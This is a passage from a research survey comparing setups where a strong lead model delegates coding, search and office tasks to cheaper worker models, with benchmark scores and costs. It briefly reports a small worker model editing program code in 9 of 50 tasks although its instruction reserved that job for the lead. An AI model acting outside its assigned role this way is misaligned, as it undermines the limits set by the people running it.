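Delegent is a modified version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. In Claude Code, the lead can start workers, which normally also run on a large model. Delegent adds a relay that sends the lead's requests to the frontier model and the workers' requests to a small model on the user's hardware.

A short instruction tells the lead what to hand over. It says the cheapest plan is the one in which the lead takes the fewest steps, because each step adds the cost of rereading. Workers should investigate, for example by finding the code behind a bug or writing a script that reproduces it, and should run the tests and report only the failures. The lead should make the code changes itself. The instruction limits reports to 150 words and warns that they can be wrong, so the lead should check any fact that a fix depends on.

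On a typical task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, the Qwen workers search the code about 24 times, read about 30 files or parts of files, and run the tests 12 times. Nearly everything they write is a temporary script, so a worker's misreading reaches the finished program only if the lead relies on it. The lead can also check most reports quickly. A worker may need dozens of steps to find the right function among thousands, but the lead can confirm it with a single look.

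### Coding: the same results for less money

Gu and Lin compared Delegent with Sol running in ordinary Claude Code on three sets of tasks. A task counts as solved if the changed program passes tests that the agent never sees. The costs below are averages per task and include only the charges for using Sol.

| | Sol alone | Sol with Qwen | Sol with MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 46 solved, $0.24 | 46 solved, $0.11 | 47 solved, $0.13 |
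| SWE-bench Pro, 75 tasks | 63 solved, $0.62 | 63 solved, $0.23 | 62 solved, $0.27 |
| DeepSWE, 50 tasks | 29 solved, $2.11 | 29 solved, $0.70 | 30 solved, $0.71 |

Of the 175 tasks, Sol solved 138 alone, 138 with Qwen and 139 with MiniCPM. A loss of a few percentage points could go unnoticed in a sample this size, but a large loss would probably have shown up.

Including the small model's cost makes little difference on long tasks. At one provider's prices, Qwen adds about 10 cents to a DeepSWE task, for a total of $0.81, or 38% of what Sol costs alone. No provider sells MiniCPM by the token, but an otherwise idle laptop can run it for little more than the price of electricity, without competing with the strong model for chips.

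MiniCPM, the weaker assistant, needed 106 calls per DeepSWE task, compared with 82 for Qwen. It also edited the program's own code in 9 of the 50 tasks, a job the instruction reserves for the lead.

Delegation saves more on longer tasks. On tasks where Sol alone would need fewer than 25 calls, delegating cuts its cost to about 60% of what it would spend working alone, though on 11% of these tasks delegating costs more. On tasks where Sol would need more than 200 calls, delegating cuts its cost to about a quarter and never costs more. One would expect this if the brief and the report cost about the same whatever the size of the job.

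Delegation is also slower. The median DeepSWE task takes 38 minutes with Qwen and 25 without it, and the short tasks in SWE-bench Verified take about twice as long. Most of the delay depends on how fast the user's hardware runs the small model.

### Search: a saving that depends on free hardware

Gu and Lin also tested Delegent on 694 questions that require searching a large collection of documents. The worker returns an answer, supporting quotations and its stated confidence. The harness looks up each quotation in the cited document and reports to the lead whether it appears there word for word. Sol answered 663 questions correctly both alone and with Qwen, but using Qwen cut the cost per question from 9.1 cents to 3.7 cents, 41% of the original cost.

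The saving was largest where Sol would have had to read the most. On most of the question sets, the search engine returns whole documents, and Sol's cost fell to between a quarter and a third of the original. On one set, Sol could instead use a command that prints only the matching lines from each file, so there was less reading to hand over and its cost fell only to 63%.

These figures leave out the cost of the small model, which matters much more here than in the coding tests. The workers made an average of 194 calls per question and reduced Sol's cost by 5.4 cents, a saving of less than 0.03 cents per call. In the coding tests, a Qwen call cost about a tenth of a cent at the provider's prices. If search calls cost that much, the workers would add about 19 cents to each question, and delegating would cost more than twice as much as using Sol alone.

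Search calls probably cost less than coding calls, because Qwen answered them without reasoning first. But a company that pays for both models would save money only if search calls cost less than a third as much. Gu and Lin couldn't calculate the total cost because their search logs don't record the tokens in each call. Their results are good evidence that a small model can take over the reading without making the answers worse, but they show a saving only for someone who already owns the hardware.

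### Copies of the lead against small assistants

Gu and Lin compared small assistants with copies of Sol on the 50 DeepSWE tasks, varying the instruction and the workers' model separately. The costs again include only the charges for Sol, relative to Sol in ordinary Claude Code.

| Workers | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Sol | 29 solved, 100% of cost | 34 solved, 60% of cost |
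| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 solved, 55% of cost | 29 solved, 33% of cost |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 solved, 51% of cost | 30 solved, 34% of cost |

"Sol alone" was therefore already working with copies. In ordinary Claude Code, Sol started copies on 98% of these tasks, and they accounted for 53% of the bill. The instruction made Sol more economical even when its workers were still copies. When the workers were small models, Sol also dropped nearly all of the 23 calls per task it had used to keep a task list and message its workers.

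With the instruction in place, replacing the copies with Qwen reduced Sol's cost from 60% to 33%. Adding Qwen's own cost brings the total to 38%, so the small model was about a third cheaper than copies doing the same job. This is the best measurement so far of how much a weak assistant saves compared with copies, and the saving is much smaller than the headline 67%.

Gu and Lin attribute about three-fifths of the 67% cost reduction to the instruction and two-fifths to the small model, but the split depends on which change comes first. Introducing Qwen first lowers the cost from 100% to 55%, and adding the instruction then lowers it to 33%. In that order, the small model accounts for two-thirds of the reduction.

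Using copies also solved 34 of the 50 tasks, five more than using Qwen, but with one run per task, that difference could easily be luck. Counting Qwen's own price, the copies cost about 46 cents more per task, or $23 in total. If the gain is real, each additional task solved cost $4.60, far less than an engineer would charge to finish one. The case for the small assistant therefore depends on whether the difference was luck, which repeated runs could settle.

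Without the instruction, the 2B model appears to have hurt Sol's performance. Sol solved 22 tasks with its help, seven fewer than alone. Sol could give the smaller model any part of the job, including parts the smaller model could not do. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheap workers helped a strong lead when they gathered information but made results worse when they wrote code.

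*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tests delegation on a larger job, rebuilding a whole program from its documentation and a working copy. The lead model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided what to delegate to its workers, which were either copies of itself or the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives average results on 30 tasks.

| | Hidden tests passed | Cost per task |
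|---|---|---|
| Sol with no workers | 76.2% | $5.69 |
| Sol with Luna workers | 74.0% | $6.08 |
| Sol with copies | 77.4% | $18.32 |

Two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the small gaps in score mean little. Luna's price per token is far lower, but using it saved no money. On a second benchmark, where the agent had only a written specification, Luna workers raised the cost from $3.02 to $5.12 and the score fell by 2.4 points.

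This also casts some doubt on the baseline in the Delegent experiments. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, Sol worked without workers, and adding copies more than tripled the cost. Some of Delegent's saving may come from replacing expensive copies that the user could have switched off. Gu and Lin don't report a run without workers or one with Sol at a lower effort setting, and either might have been the cheapest sensible way to use Sol alone.

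Garg, Nitin and Huang, in *Terminus-4B*, did compare a small assistant with a lead that had no workers. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for one job, running commands and reporting the results, and found that it often did this job better than frontier models. It reduced the lead's token use by up to about 30% without hurting performance. Delegent saved much more, but the assistant in *Terminus-4B* did less, since it didn't investigate the code.

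### The lead's working style

Gu and Lin repeated the DeepSWE test with Claude Opus 5.5 as the lead. The results with a small worker are averages over Qwen and MiniCPM.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone, of 50 | 29 | 34 |
| Solved with a small worker | 29.5 | 38 |
| Lead's steps per task, alone | 84 | 18 |
| Lead's steps per task, with a small worker | 47 | 13 |
| Steps per task handed to the worker | 94 | 21 |
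| Words in each brief | 45 | 130 |
| Lead's cost, relative to working alone | 34% | 69% |

Sol edits, tests and fixes in a long loop, and it can hand most of the testing to the worker. Opus plans first and makes its first edit at step 7, compared with step 18 for Sol. It mostly uses the worker before that edit, to gather information about the code it will change.

Their briefs differ accordingly. In one task, which was to add module-loading options to a small programming language, Sol's brief was for the worker to inspect the module loader and related code and identify which files to change. Opus's brief contained specific questions, such as how the loader resolves a path and whether it stores modules it has already loaded.

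The argument from human staff depends on much of an expert's job being routine. For an AI lead, the amount of routine work depends partly on how it approaches a task. Opus solved more tasks than Sol while creating much less work that a weaker model could take over. If more capable models tend to work like Opus, using assistants will save a smaller share of the total cost. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Opus may have had an advantage in Anthropic's own harness.

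Opus solved about four more tasks with a small worker than alone. It sometimes had the worker check Opus's changes, for example by finding out whether each failing test had also failed before the change, and this kind of help might improve the work. But the gain could also come from the instruction Opus was given, or from chance, because Gu and Lin didn't test the same instruction with copies of Opus as workers. They claim only that delegation did no harm.

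### Partial routing: deciding from past runs

Gu and Lin themselves decided what a small model should do. Arya and Jain instead base that decision on records of how both models have performed, a method they call *partial routing*.

First, the lead and the worker each do the same set of tasks alone. Another model, the annotator, reads the records and labels every step with a type of subtask, adding a new type when none fits. A judge model then scores the lead's and the worker's work on each subtask from 0 to 10, without being told which model did which. The comparison also counts the tokens each model used on each subtask.

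For web applications, the annotator found nine types of subtask in 1,055 steps, including styling pages, writing server code and checking that the application works. Repeated judging gave nearly the same scores, but nobody compared them with human judgments.

The method calculates three quantities for each subtask:

Saving = 1 − (worker's cost / lead's cost)

Risk = ½ × (average drop in quality) + ½ × (worst drop in quality)

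*D* = *δ* × Saving − (1 − *δ*) × Risk

The drop in quality is the lead's score minus the worker's on the same task, divided by 10. If the average or worst drop is below zero, it counts as zero. The user sets *δ*, between 0 and 1, to control how much saving money matters relative to quality. The lead's prompt instructs it to delegate a subtask if *D* is at least 0.15 and to keep it if *D* is −0.15 or less. The lead decides case by case when *D* is between those values, and also on any subtask with unreliable scores. It always does the planning and wrapping up itself.

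On server code, the lead spent 11.7 cents per task and the worker 2.7 cents, a saving of 0.77. The average drop in quality was 0.24 and the worst was 0.45, so the risk is 0.345. The decision then depends on *δ*:

| *δ* | *δ* × Saving | (1 − *δ*) × Risk | *D* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.31 | −0.23 | Keep |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 | Case by case |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.49 | Delegate |

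At *δ* = 0.75, the quality scores have almost no influence. Even at the maximum risk of 1, *D* reaches 0.15 for any saving above 53%, and the worker saved at least 60% on every subtask in both benchmarks Arya and Jain used. A low score for the worker therefore couldn't make the lead keep a subtask, and inconsistent scores could at most leave the decision to the lead. In practice, the guidance was to hand over nearly everything except planning and finishing. This setting gave the best results on both benchmarks, so the experiments don't show that measuring quality improved the decisions.

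### Results on ViBench and Terminal-Bench

In *ViBench*, an agent builds a web application from a description in ordinary language, and a second agent grades it by using it in a browser. Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2026) checked 1,082 of the grader's steps against human experts and found 99% agreement. On this benchmark, the lead model was GLM 5.2 and the worker was MiniMax M3, which costs about a quarter as much per token. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the lead was GPT-6.1 Sol and the worker was GPT-6 Luna.

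Arya and Jain work at Georgian, an investment firm, and disclose that it has invested in Replit, which sells an AI coding agent. Georgian and Replit built ViBench together. According to Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check*, Georgian also led Replit's $400 million funding round in March 2026. Replit would benefit from a cheaper way to build applications, so the results on Terminal-Bench, which comes from a different group, are a useful check.

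The table covers ten applications, each built three times, and 23 command-line tasks, each run twice. None of these was used to prepare the guidance.

| | ViBench cost | ViBench score | Terminal-Bench cost | Terminal-Bench pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | $0.83 | 70.2 | $1.17 | 54.3% |
| Worker alone | $0.20 | 46.9 | $0.39 | 8.7% |
| Lead with a plan, no worker | $0.50 | 68.9 | $0.99 | 58.7% |
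| Lead and worker, no guidance | $0.59 | 75.6 | $1.07 | 54.3% |
| Partial routing, *δ* = 0.10 | $0.60 | 65.4 | $0.98 | 54.3% |
| Partial routing, *δ* = 0.40 | $0.66 | 72.9 | $1.08 | 54.3% |
| Partial routing, *δ* = 0.75 | $0.67 | 78.5 | $1.19 | 60.9% |

At *δ* = 0.75, partial routing raised the ViBench score by 8.3 points and cut the cost by 19%. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the pass rate by 6.6 points at about the same cost. The plan in the third row is just the list of subtasks and their descriptions, placed in the lead's prompt.

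On Terminal-Bench, the gain is three passes, from 25 of 46 runs to 28, which is well within the range of chance. With the plan alone, the lead passed 27 runs and cost 16% less than without it. At *δ* = 0.10, the lead had the list of subtasks and could use a worker but never delegated, and it still cost 16% less than working without the list. Every version that used the worker cost more than that. The saving therefore came from the list, and using the worker cancelled some or all of it.

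Luna's heavy token use explains much of this. At *δ* = 0.75, workers took 86% of the steps and accounted for 35% of the cost, or about 41 cents per task, which cancelled out the drop of about 39 cents in the lead's own spending. Delegent kept its savings partly because Sol still wrote the code. In partial routing, Luna wrote most of it, so the lead had a lot of weak work to check and fix. The pass rate didn't suffer, probably because Sol was prompted to verify everything that came back.

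The median task also took 69 minutes, compared with 14 for Sol alone. Terminal-Bench allows eight hours, so the delay didn't affect the grades, but a person waiting for the result would notice it.

The gain on ViBench is larger, and the plan alone didn't produce it. Arya and Jain suggest that workers help by keeping the lead's context short, as Wilson Lin suspected at Cursor. If so, using copies of the lead as workers should help just as much, but they didn't test this.

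Part of the saving probably came from builds in which the lead delegated nothing. Without guidance, the lead used a worker in only 10 of the 30 builds, yet the average cost across all 30 fell by 24 cents. If those ten builds produced the whole saving, they must have saved about 72 cents each, when an average build by the lead alone cost only 83 cents. The lead's prompt included the claims that delegating saves money and verifying keeps the build correct, which may have been enough to change how it worked even when it didn't delegate. No run tested this by giving the same prompt to a lead that had no access to a worker.

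Results also varied a lot between applications. On the five applications used to prepare the guidance, the lead scored slightly lower with an unguided worker than it did alone, but on the other ten it scored 5.3 points higher with the worker. The plan alone lowered the score by 12.1 points on those five and by 1.3 on the other ten. With so few applications, a gain of a few points over unguided delegation is weak evidence that the guidance helps.

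Preparing the guidance for ViBench cost about $30, not counting the builds needed to produce the records. At a saving of 16 cents per build, a company would recover the $30 after about 190 builds. The expense is reasonable for a service that builds applications all day, but not for a company that wants only one application.

### When the lead is stronger

Arya and Jain also ran partial routing once with a different pair of models on each benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the pair passed 15 of the 23 tasks at $1.91 each, compared with 14 at $2.06 for Kimi alone. A one-task difference in a single run is weak evidence of a difference in quality.

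The ViBench result is more interesting, because the new lead, GPT-6.1 Sol, was much better at the job than GLM.

| | ViBench score | Cost per build |
|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 93.4 | $0.82 |
| Sol with Luna, *δ* = 0.75 | 88.2 | $0.30 |
| Luna alone | 73.6 | $0.04 |

Partial routing saved 63% of the cost, but the score fell by 5.2 points instead of rising. Help improves a stronger lead's results less, and giving part of its work to a weaker model hurts them more. A company should accept the lower score only if those 5.2 points are worth less than 52 cents per build. That might be true for a prototype, but a company that takes payments through the finished application would probably pay for Sol to do the whole job.

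Luna alone also scored slightly higher than GLM alone, at about a twentieth of the cost. A GLM user could therefore have saved far more by giving the whole job to this small model than by pairing GLM with an assistant.

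## Two experiments on the limits of delegation

In Arya and Jain's last test, Sol's applications cost much less when Luna did part of the work, but they were also worse. Two studies from October 2026 give more evidence on when delegation does harm. Researchers at Cohere, which develops language models, varied which part of a programming job the workers did and which model they ran on. A group at Westlake University and Zhejiang University tested office tasks and recorded how often a lead delegated work it could have done itself.

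### How Cohere's teams divided the work

The Cohere study, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, uses ProgramBench, a set of 200 programs ranging from small command-line utilities to the PHP interpreter. For each program, an agent gets the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. It must write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests score the result. All ProgramBench scores below are averages out of 100.

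The lead usually decided how many workers to use, up to five, and each worker saw only its own brief. Samway and colleagues told the lead at which stage to use them:

- In *planning*, workers run the original program to find out how it behaves, and the lead writes and checks the code.
- In *implementation*, workers write the parts of the new program, and the lead does the planning, assembly and checking.
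- In *verification*, workers look for errors in the program the lead has written.

Another version used workers at all three stages. The models were the GPT-5.6 versions of Sol, Terra and Luna, all at medium effort. Working alone, Sol scored 57.7 and Luna 37.4, so Luna is a reasonable example of an assistant for this job.

Samway and colleagues define a team's efficiency as its gain in score divided by its extra cost, both relative to the lead working alone:

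efficiency = (*R*<sub>team</sub> − *R*<sub>alone</sub>) / (*C*<sub>team</sub> − *C*<sub>alone</sub>)

Here *R* is the average score and *C* is the cost of running all 200 tasks. Sol with planning workers that also run on Sol scores 5.9 points higher and costs about $172 more, a gain of 3.4 points per $100.

### Cheap workers as explorers and as programmers

The table gives scores and costs per task for teams led by Sol, in runs where Sol kept working while its workers did. For comparison, Sol alone scored 57.7 and cost $0.38 per task.

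| Workers' stage | Sol workers | Luna workers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 63.6, $1.24 | 60.5, $0.50 |
| Implementation | 59.3, $0.84 | 56.3, $0.45 |
| Verification | 59.1, $1.15 | 58.1, $0.48 |
| All three | 63.2, $2.55 | 58.1, $0.72 |

When Sol could delegate at any stage to copies of itself, the team beat Sol alone but cost three to seven times as much. Delegating only the planning gave the same score for half the price of delegating at any stage.

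Luna planners added 2.8 points for 12 cents, while Sol planners added 5.9 points for 86 cents, so Luna planners provided almost half the gain for about a seventh of the extra cost. But when Luna wrote the code, the team scored 1.4 points less than Sol alone and cost 7 cents more. This drop is small but probably real, because each figure is an average of three runs and the drop was almost the same when the lead waited for its workers.

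Planners using Luna, the weaker model, improved on Sol's own work, but copies of Sol improved on it about twice as much, so Luna's only advantage was its lower price.

Samway and colleagues also calculate that a dollar spent on Luna planners buys about 13 times as much improvement as a dollar spent on Sol planners. That figure comes from runs in which the lead waited for its workers. In those runs, the Luna planners added only about two cents to the cost of each task, so a tiny change in cost would change the ratio a lot. In the runs shown in the table, the ratio is about 3.4.

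Sol could also improve a good deal without help. The baseline of 57.7 comes from Sol with instructions to plan, implement and then verify. Without them it scored 52.1 and cost 24 cents, so the instructions added 5.6 points for 14 cents. That is twice as much as the Luna planners added for a similar sum. Because every model ran at medium effort, the experiment doesn't show how much more Sol could have gained by thinking for longer.

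One arrangement did save money. When Sol could use Luna workers at any stage, without detailed instructions, and waited for their reports, it scored 57.5 for 31 cents. This was 18% cheaper than the fully instructed Sol working alone, with practically the same score, but each task took about four minutes instead of two and a half.

### More workers or a better lead

Samway and colleagues set the number of Luna workers under Sol at 2, 4, 8 or 16. The score rose with each increase in the number of planners, for a total gain of 2.2 points from 2 to 16. Adding programmers or checkers helped only up to four. Going from 4 to 16 lowered the score by 1.5 points for programmers and 1.1 for checkers, though either drop could be due to chance.

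The records of these runs suggest why. Each planner ran the original program about seven times, however many other planners there were, so a bigger team brought back more information. The lead received about 17,000 characters of reports from 2 planners and 75,000 from 16. Adding programmers only divided the same plan into smaller pieces. Their briefs shrank from about 1,400 characters to 400, and each programmer ran the original program only about once.

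The programmers almost never edited the same file, so they avoided the conflicts that Cursor's first swarm had. The share of edits made by Luna, the weaker model, rose from 54% to 85%, but the lead did no more checking. After the last report came in, it ran the original program five or six times whether it was combining the work of 2 programmers or 16.

With 16 Luna planners, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Judging by the costs, that all-Sol team must be the one that delegated every stage, at $2.55 per task. A team with Sol planners scored slightly higher than the all-Sol team for $1.24 per task. Compared with that team, the team with 16 Luna planners costs only about 38% less and scores 1.8 points lower.

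Upgrading the lead raises the score more than upgrading the planners, and it costs less. With Luna planners, replacing a Terra lead with Sol raises the score from 51.6 to 60.5 and costs 30 cents more per task. Keeping the Sol lead and replacing the Luna planners with Sol planners adds only 3.1 points and costs 74 cents more per task. Terra with Luna planners also scores well below Sol alone, so the planners don't make up for a weaker lead.

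Letting the agents message each other during the work made no difference to all-Sol teams but lowered the scores of all-Luna teams by 7.1 points. About half of the messages Luna workers tried to send failed, typically because they addressed the recipient incorrectly or wrote to an agent that didn't exist. Coordination evidently hurts performance more when the workers are weak, even if their tokens are cheap.

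### Why cheap programmers worked for Cursor

Cursor's swarms passed every test with Composer 2.5 writing all the code, so having a cheap model write the code doesn't always lower quality. The two experiments differ in how fully the briefs could specify the work, how strong the cheap model was, and how much review followed. Nobody has tried Luna in Cursor's swarm or Composer in Cohere's, so any explanation of their different results is partly inference.

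Cursor's planners could write their briefs from SQLite's manual, but in ProgramBench an agent has to discover much of the program's behaviour by running it. A programmer who gets a short brief and doesn't run the program will have to guess any behaviour the brief leaves out.

A second benchmark in the Cohere study fits this explanation. In Commit0-Lite, agents rebuild 16 Python libraries, but they start with the file layout, an empty version of each function and all the tests. The plan is largely done, so the agents mainly have to fill in many independent functions. Implementation was the best single stage to delegate in eight of the ten arrangements tested. The evidence is weak because each arrangement ran only once and Sol already got a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries. The tests also let a programmer check its own work, so a better plan may not be the only reason for the difference.

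But a fuller brief doesn't seem to be enough. When Sol used workers at all three stages, it had the planners' reports before it assigned any code. Under its instructions, it also had to include in every brief the required behaviour, the evidence for it, the files to edit and the checks to run. With Luna workers, the team still scored 2.4 points less than when Luna only planned. With Sol workers, the difference was just 0.4 points. Since the instructions were the same, the workers' ability probably matters a great deal.

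Composer is probably a much better programmer than Luna. By Cursor's figures, it does about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at command-line work. Opus 4.7 alone scored about 50 on ProgramBench, compared with 37 for Luna. If Composer's ability carries over to ProgramBench, Composer is closer to Sol than to Luna. This explanation is the best supported of the three, because the Cohere study directly compared strong and weak programmers in the same role.

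Differences in review may matter too. Cursor had separate agents check the code, and its swarms worked for hours, so they had many chances to find and fix a worker's mistakes, while Sol with Luna programmers finished in three and a half minutes. Cursor also let its swarms continue until they passed every test. Under that rule, a careless programmer makes the project cost more but doesn't lower the final score. Cohere's teams stopped well short of a perfect score, so any mistakes left in their code lowered their score. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore arise because one experiment measured cost and the other measured quality.

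### Needless delegation in office work

A lead can also do worse by delegating work it should have done itself. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 166 office tasks in areas such as course administration, online shops and academic research. In one, an agent has to read a guide to writing literature surveys, find five relevant papers, enter their methods and results in a spreadsheet, and make a slide presentation.

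The researchers wrote an ideal plan for each task. They judged that the lead should use workers on 89 tasks and could efficiently do the other 77 alone. A model's *under-delegation rate* is the share of the 89 tasks on which it used no workers, and its *over-delegation rate* is the share of the 77 on which it used at least one. Each model also did every task as a single agent.

The workers had specialised roles such as financial analyst or report writer, but they were probably not assistants in the sense used here, because they almost certainly ran on the same model as the lead. Each result lists a single model and a single set of prices, and the workers' profiles specify their instructions and tools but not their model. If the workers did run on the lead's model, the results show how well a model delegates to copies of itself, not to a weaker model.

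The table compares each model with and without access to workers. "Newly solved" tasks are those the model failed alone but solved when it could delegate, and "newly failed" tasks are the reverse.

| Model | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Newly solved | Newly failed | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 51% | 26 | 9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 60% | 16% | 20 | 3 | +10.2 |
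| GLM-5.3 | 65% | 9% | 16 | 9 | +4.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 9% | 80% | 26 | 20 | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51% | 27% | 7 | 5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57% | 17% | 11 | 11 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 39% | 15 | 22 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 8% | 9 | 45 | −21.7 |

Most of the open-weight models solved more tasks with workers available, usually at a higher cost (about $1.00 more per task for Qwen 3.8 Max). The two closed models, Sonnet 5 and Sol, solved fewer tasks with workers and also cost more. But only the changes for Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Sol are too large to attribute easily to chance.

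Even some of the larger gains had little to do with delegation. Kimi K3 was the only model that solved more tasks while also taking fewer steps and costing less, but it used no workers in 89 of the 130 cases where it did better. Across all eight models, nearly half of the improvements came in cases where the model used no workers. The longer instructions may have helped these models work better alone, or the improvements may have been due to chance. The harness was also a modified version of Kimi-Code, which was made by Kimi K3's developer, and this may have given that model an advantage.

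Sol used workers on 154 of the 166 tasks, and its average cost per task rose by $4.20. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of its 45 new failures to workers' mistakes that passed into later steps. In one task about teaching assistants' workloads, which Sol had solved alone in 21 steps, a worker skimmed the data and returned an incomplete summary. Other workers then used the summary to create a spreadsheet and emails without checking it.

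Sol also tended to run workers one after another when they could have run at the same time. In a task about course enrolment, it ran four workers in turn and took 63 steps, compared with 25 when it worked alone. GLM-5.3 ran its workers in parallel on the same task and took 23 steps, compared with 36 alone.

Yet the same version of Sol did better with copies of itself in the Cohere study. One possible reason is that the two harnesses had different instructions for handling reports. In Cohere's, the lead was to treat them as "evidence, not authority", while in the office harness it was to trust any report that met the agreed requirements. The other models in the office tests had that instruction too, so it can't be the whole explanation, but it would have most harmed a model that delegated nearly everything.

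The over- and under-delegation rates also depend on the researchers' view of when workers are useful. They designed their plans to run as much work in parallel as possible and keep the lead's context short, not to save money. In another test, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plans, and it followed them almost perfectly. Their published ratios imply that, compared with a single agent, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps on the tasks it delegated and solved, but cost more than three times as much. It solved no more tasks than before. A company that wasn't in a hurry would have done better by under-delegating, which the researchers count as a mistake.

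### Do stronger models gain less from dividing the work?

Ding and colleagues' results don't clearly show that stronger models have less to gain from teams. Sol lost the most, but it also delegated far more often than it should have, and Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max are strong models too. Other researchers have tested the idea more directly.

In 2025, Anthropic reported large gains from a multi-agent research system. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites the company's figure that such agents use 15 times as many tokens, which makes it hard to tell whether teamwork or extra computing produced the gains. Kim and colleagues therefore gave single agents and teams the same tools and the same total number of steps. They compared four kinds of team with a single agent on six benchmarks, using nine models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

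The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, teams with a lead agent raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three steps. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and then a third crafted the wall.

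Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to help when a single agent solved less than about 45% of the tasks and to do harm above that. The threshold comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*s*,

where *s* is how many standard deviations the single agent's success rate is above average. The effect reaches zero at *s* = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. If this rule held in general, models would outgrow teams as they improved.

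Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. The key term in the model loses statistical significance after a correction that Kim and colleagues applied. Comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score also introduces a bias. An agent that happens to do well alone will appear to gain less from a team, even if the team's real effect is always the same.

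To avoid that bias, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability on separate tasks. They tested teams in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and a phone company. Each team had three agents running on the same model. One talked to the customer, one used the company's database and one advised on its policies. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that met the study's basic checks, and tied in the other. Under the 45% rule, the team should have done better in two of those combinations, but it did worse by 13 and 22 points.

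These teams were flawed, though, because the agent that gave the orders couldn't see the details of the database tools. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. The models were also small. Yang and Shi couldn't establish whether stronger models gained less from teams, because their results were compatible with either a steep decline or a moderate increase in the gain. The study is better evidence that splitting up a single conversation is a bad idea than that models need teams less as they get stronger.

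Many studies that do find gains use too weak a comparison. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies that compare teams with single agents. In 123 comparisons, the team beat one attempt by a single agent, but in 53 of these the gain disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. The most common of five independent answers was right 74.7% of the time and took less computing than the debate.

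Communication between agents can help only under certain conditions. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X*<sub>shared</sub> the information every agent has, and *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*K*</sub> the information that only one agent has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if

*I*(*Y*; *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*K*</sub> | *X*<sub>shared</sub>) = 0,

then *I*(*Y*; messages | *X*<sub>shared</sub>) = 0 as well. The expression *I*(*A*; *B* | *C*) stands for how much *B* reveals about *A* to someone who already has *C*. In other words, if the agents' private information adds nothing to what they all have, their messages can't add anything either. The proof assumes that the agents don't use tools. A real model may still benefit from a discussion because it gives the model more chances to think, but it could use the same computing to think alone.

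This may explain why planners helped on ProgramBench. Each planner ran a different part of the original program and reported evidence the lead didn't have, while the programmers mostly worked from information the lead had already given them.

The same criticism about repeated attempts applies to the Cohere study. A Sol team with Sol planners costs about as much as three attempts by Sol alone. Two attempts by Sol at the same task differ by 6.6 points on average, so always picking the best of three would gain roughly 5 points, nearly as much as the team's 5.9. This estimate is rough, and picking the best attempt would require a reliable way to compare each program with the original. But it suggests that spending more could produce much of the team's gain even if the work weren't divided.

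The Cohere study is still useful for comparing leads of different strength, because they all worked in the same way. The table gives each lead's ProgramBench scores alone and with planning workers.

| Lead | Alone | With copies as planners | With Luna planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.4 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47.1 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.7 | 63.6 | 60.5 |

With copies of themselves as planners, Luna gained 5.1 points, Terra 4.4 and Sol 5.9. Stronger models did not appear to gain less, even though two of the three were already above the 45% threshold. This doesn't refute the rule, because Kim and colleagues held the budget constant, while Cohere's teams could use more.

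Tests of other models on 30 of the ProgramBench tasks suggest that a lead may need a certain level of ability to benefit from delegating. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash delegated readily but gained nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the next version, gained up to 3 points, but this could be chance, given so few tasks.

The gain from Luna planners shrinks as the lead gets stronger, from 5.1 points when Luna leads to 4.5 for Terra and 2.8 for Sol. For Terra, Luna planners were as good as copies of Terra and cut the team's cost from 42 to 20 cents per task. For Sol, they provided less than half of the gain from copies of Sol. On this evidence, better models will still benefit from dividing up exploratory work, but cheap assistants will have to improve along with them to provide most of that benefit. A stronger lead may also leave less for assistants to do, as Claude Opus 5.5 did compared with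 GPT-6.1 Sol in Gu and Lin's tests.

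## When the weaker system runs the job and consults the stronger one

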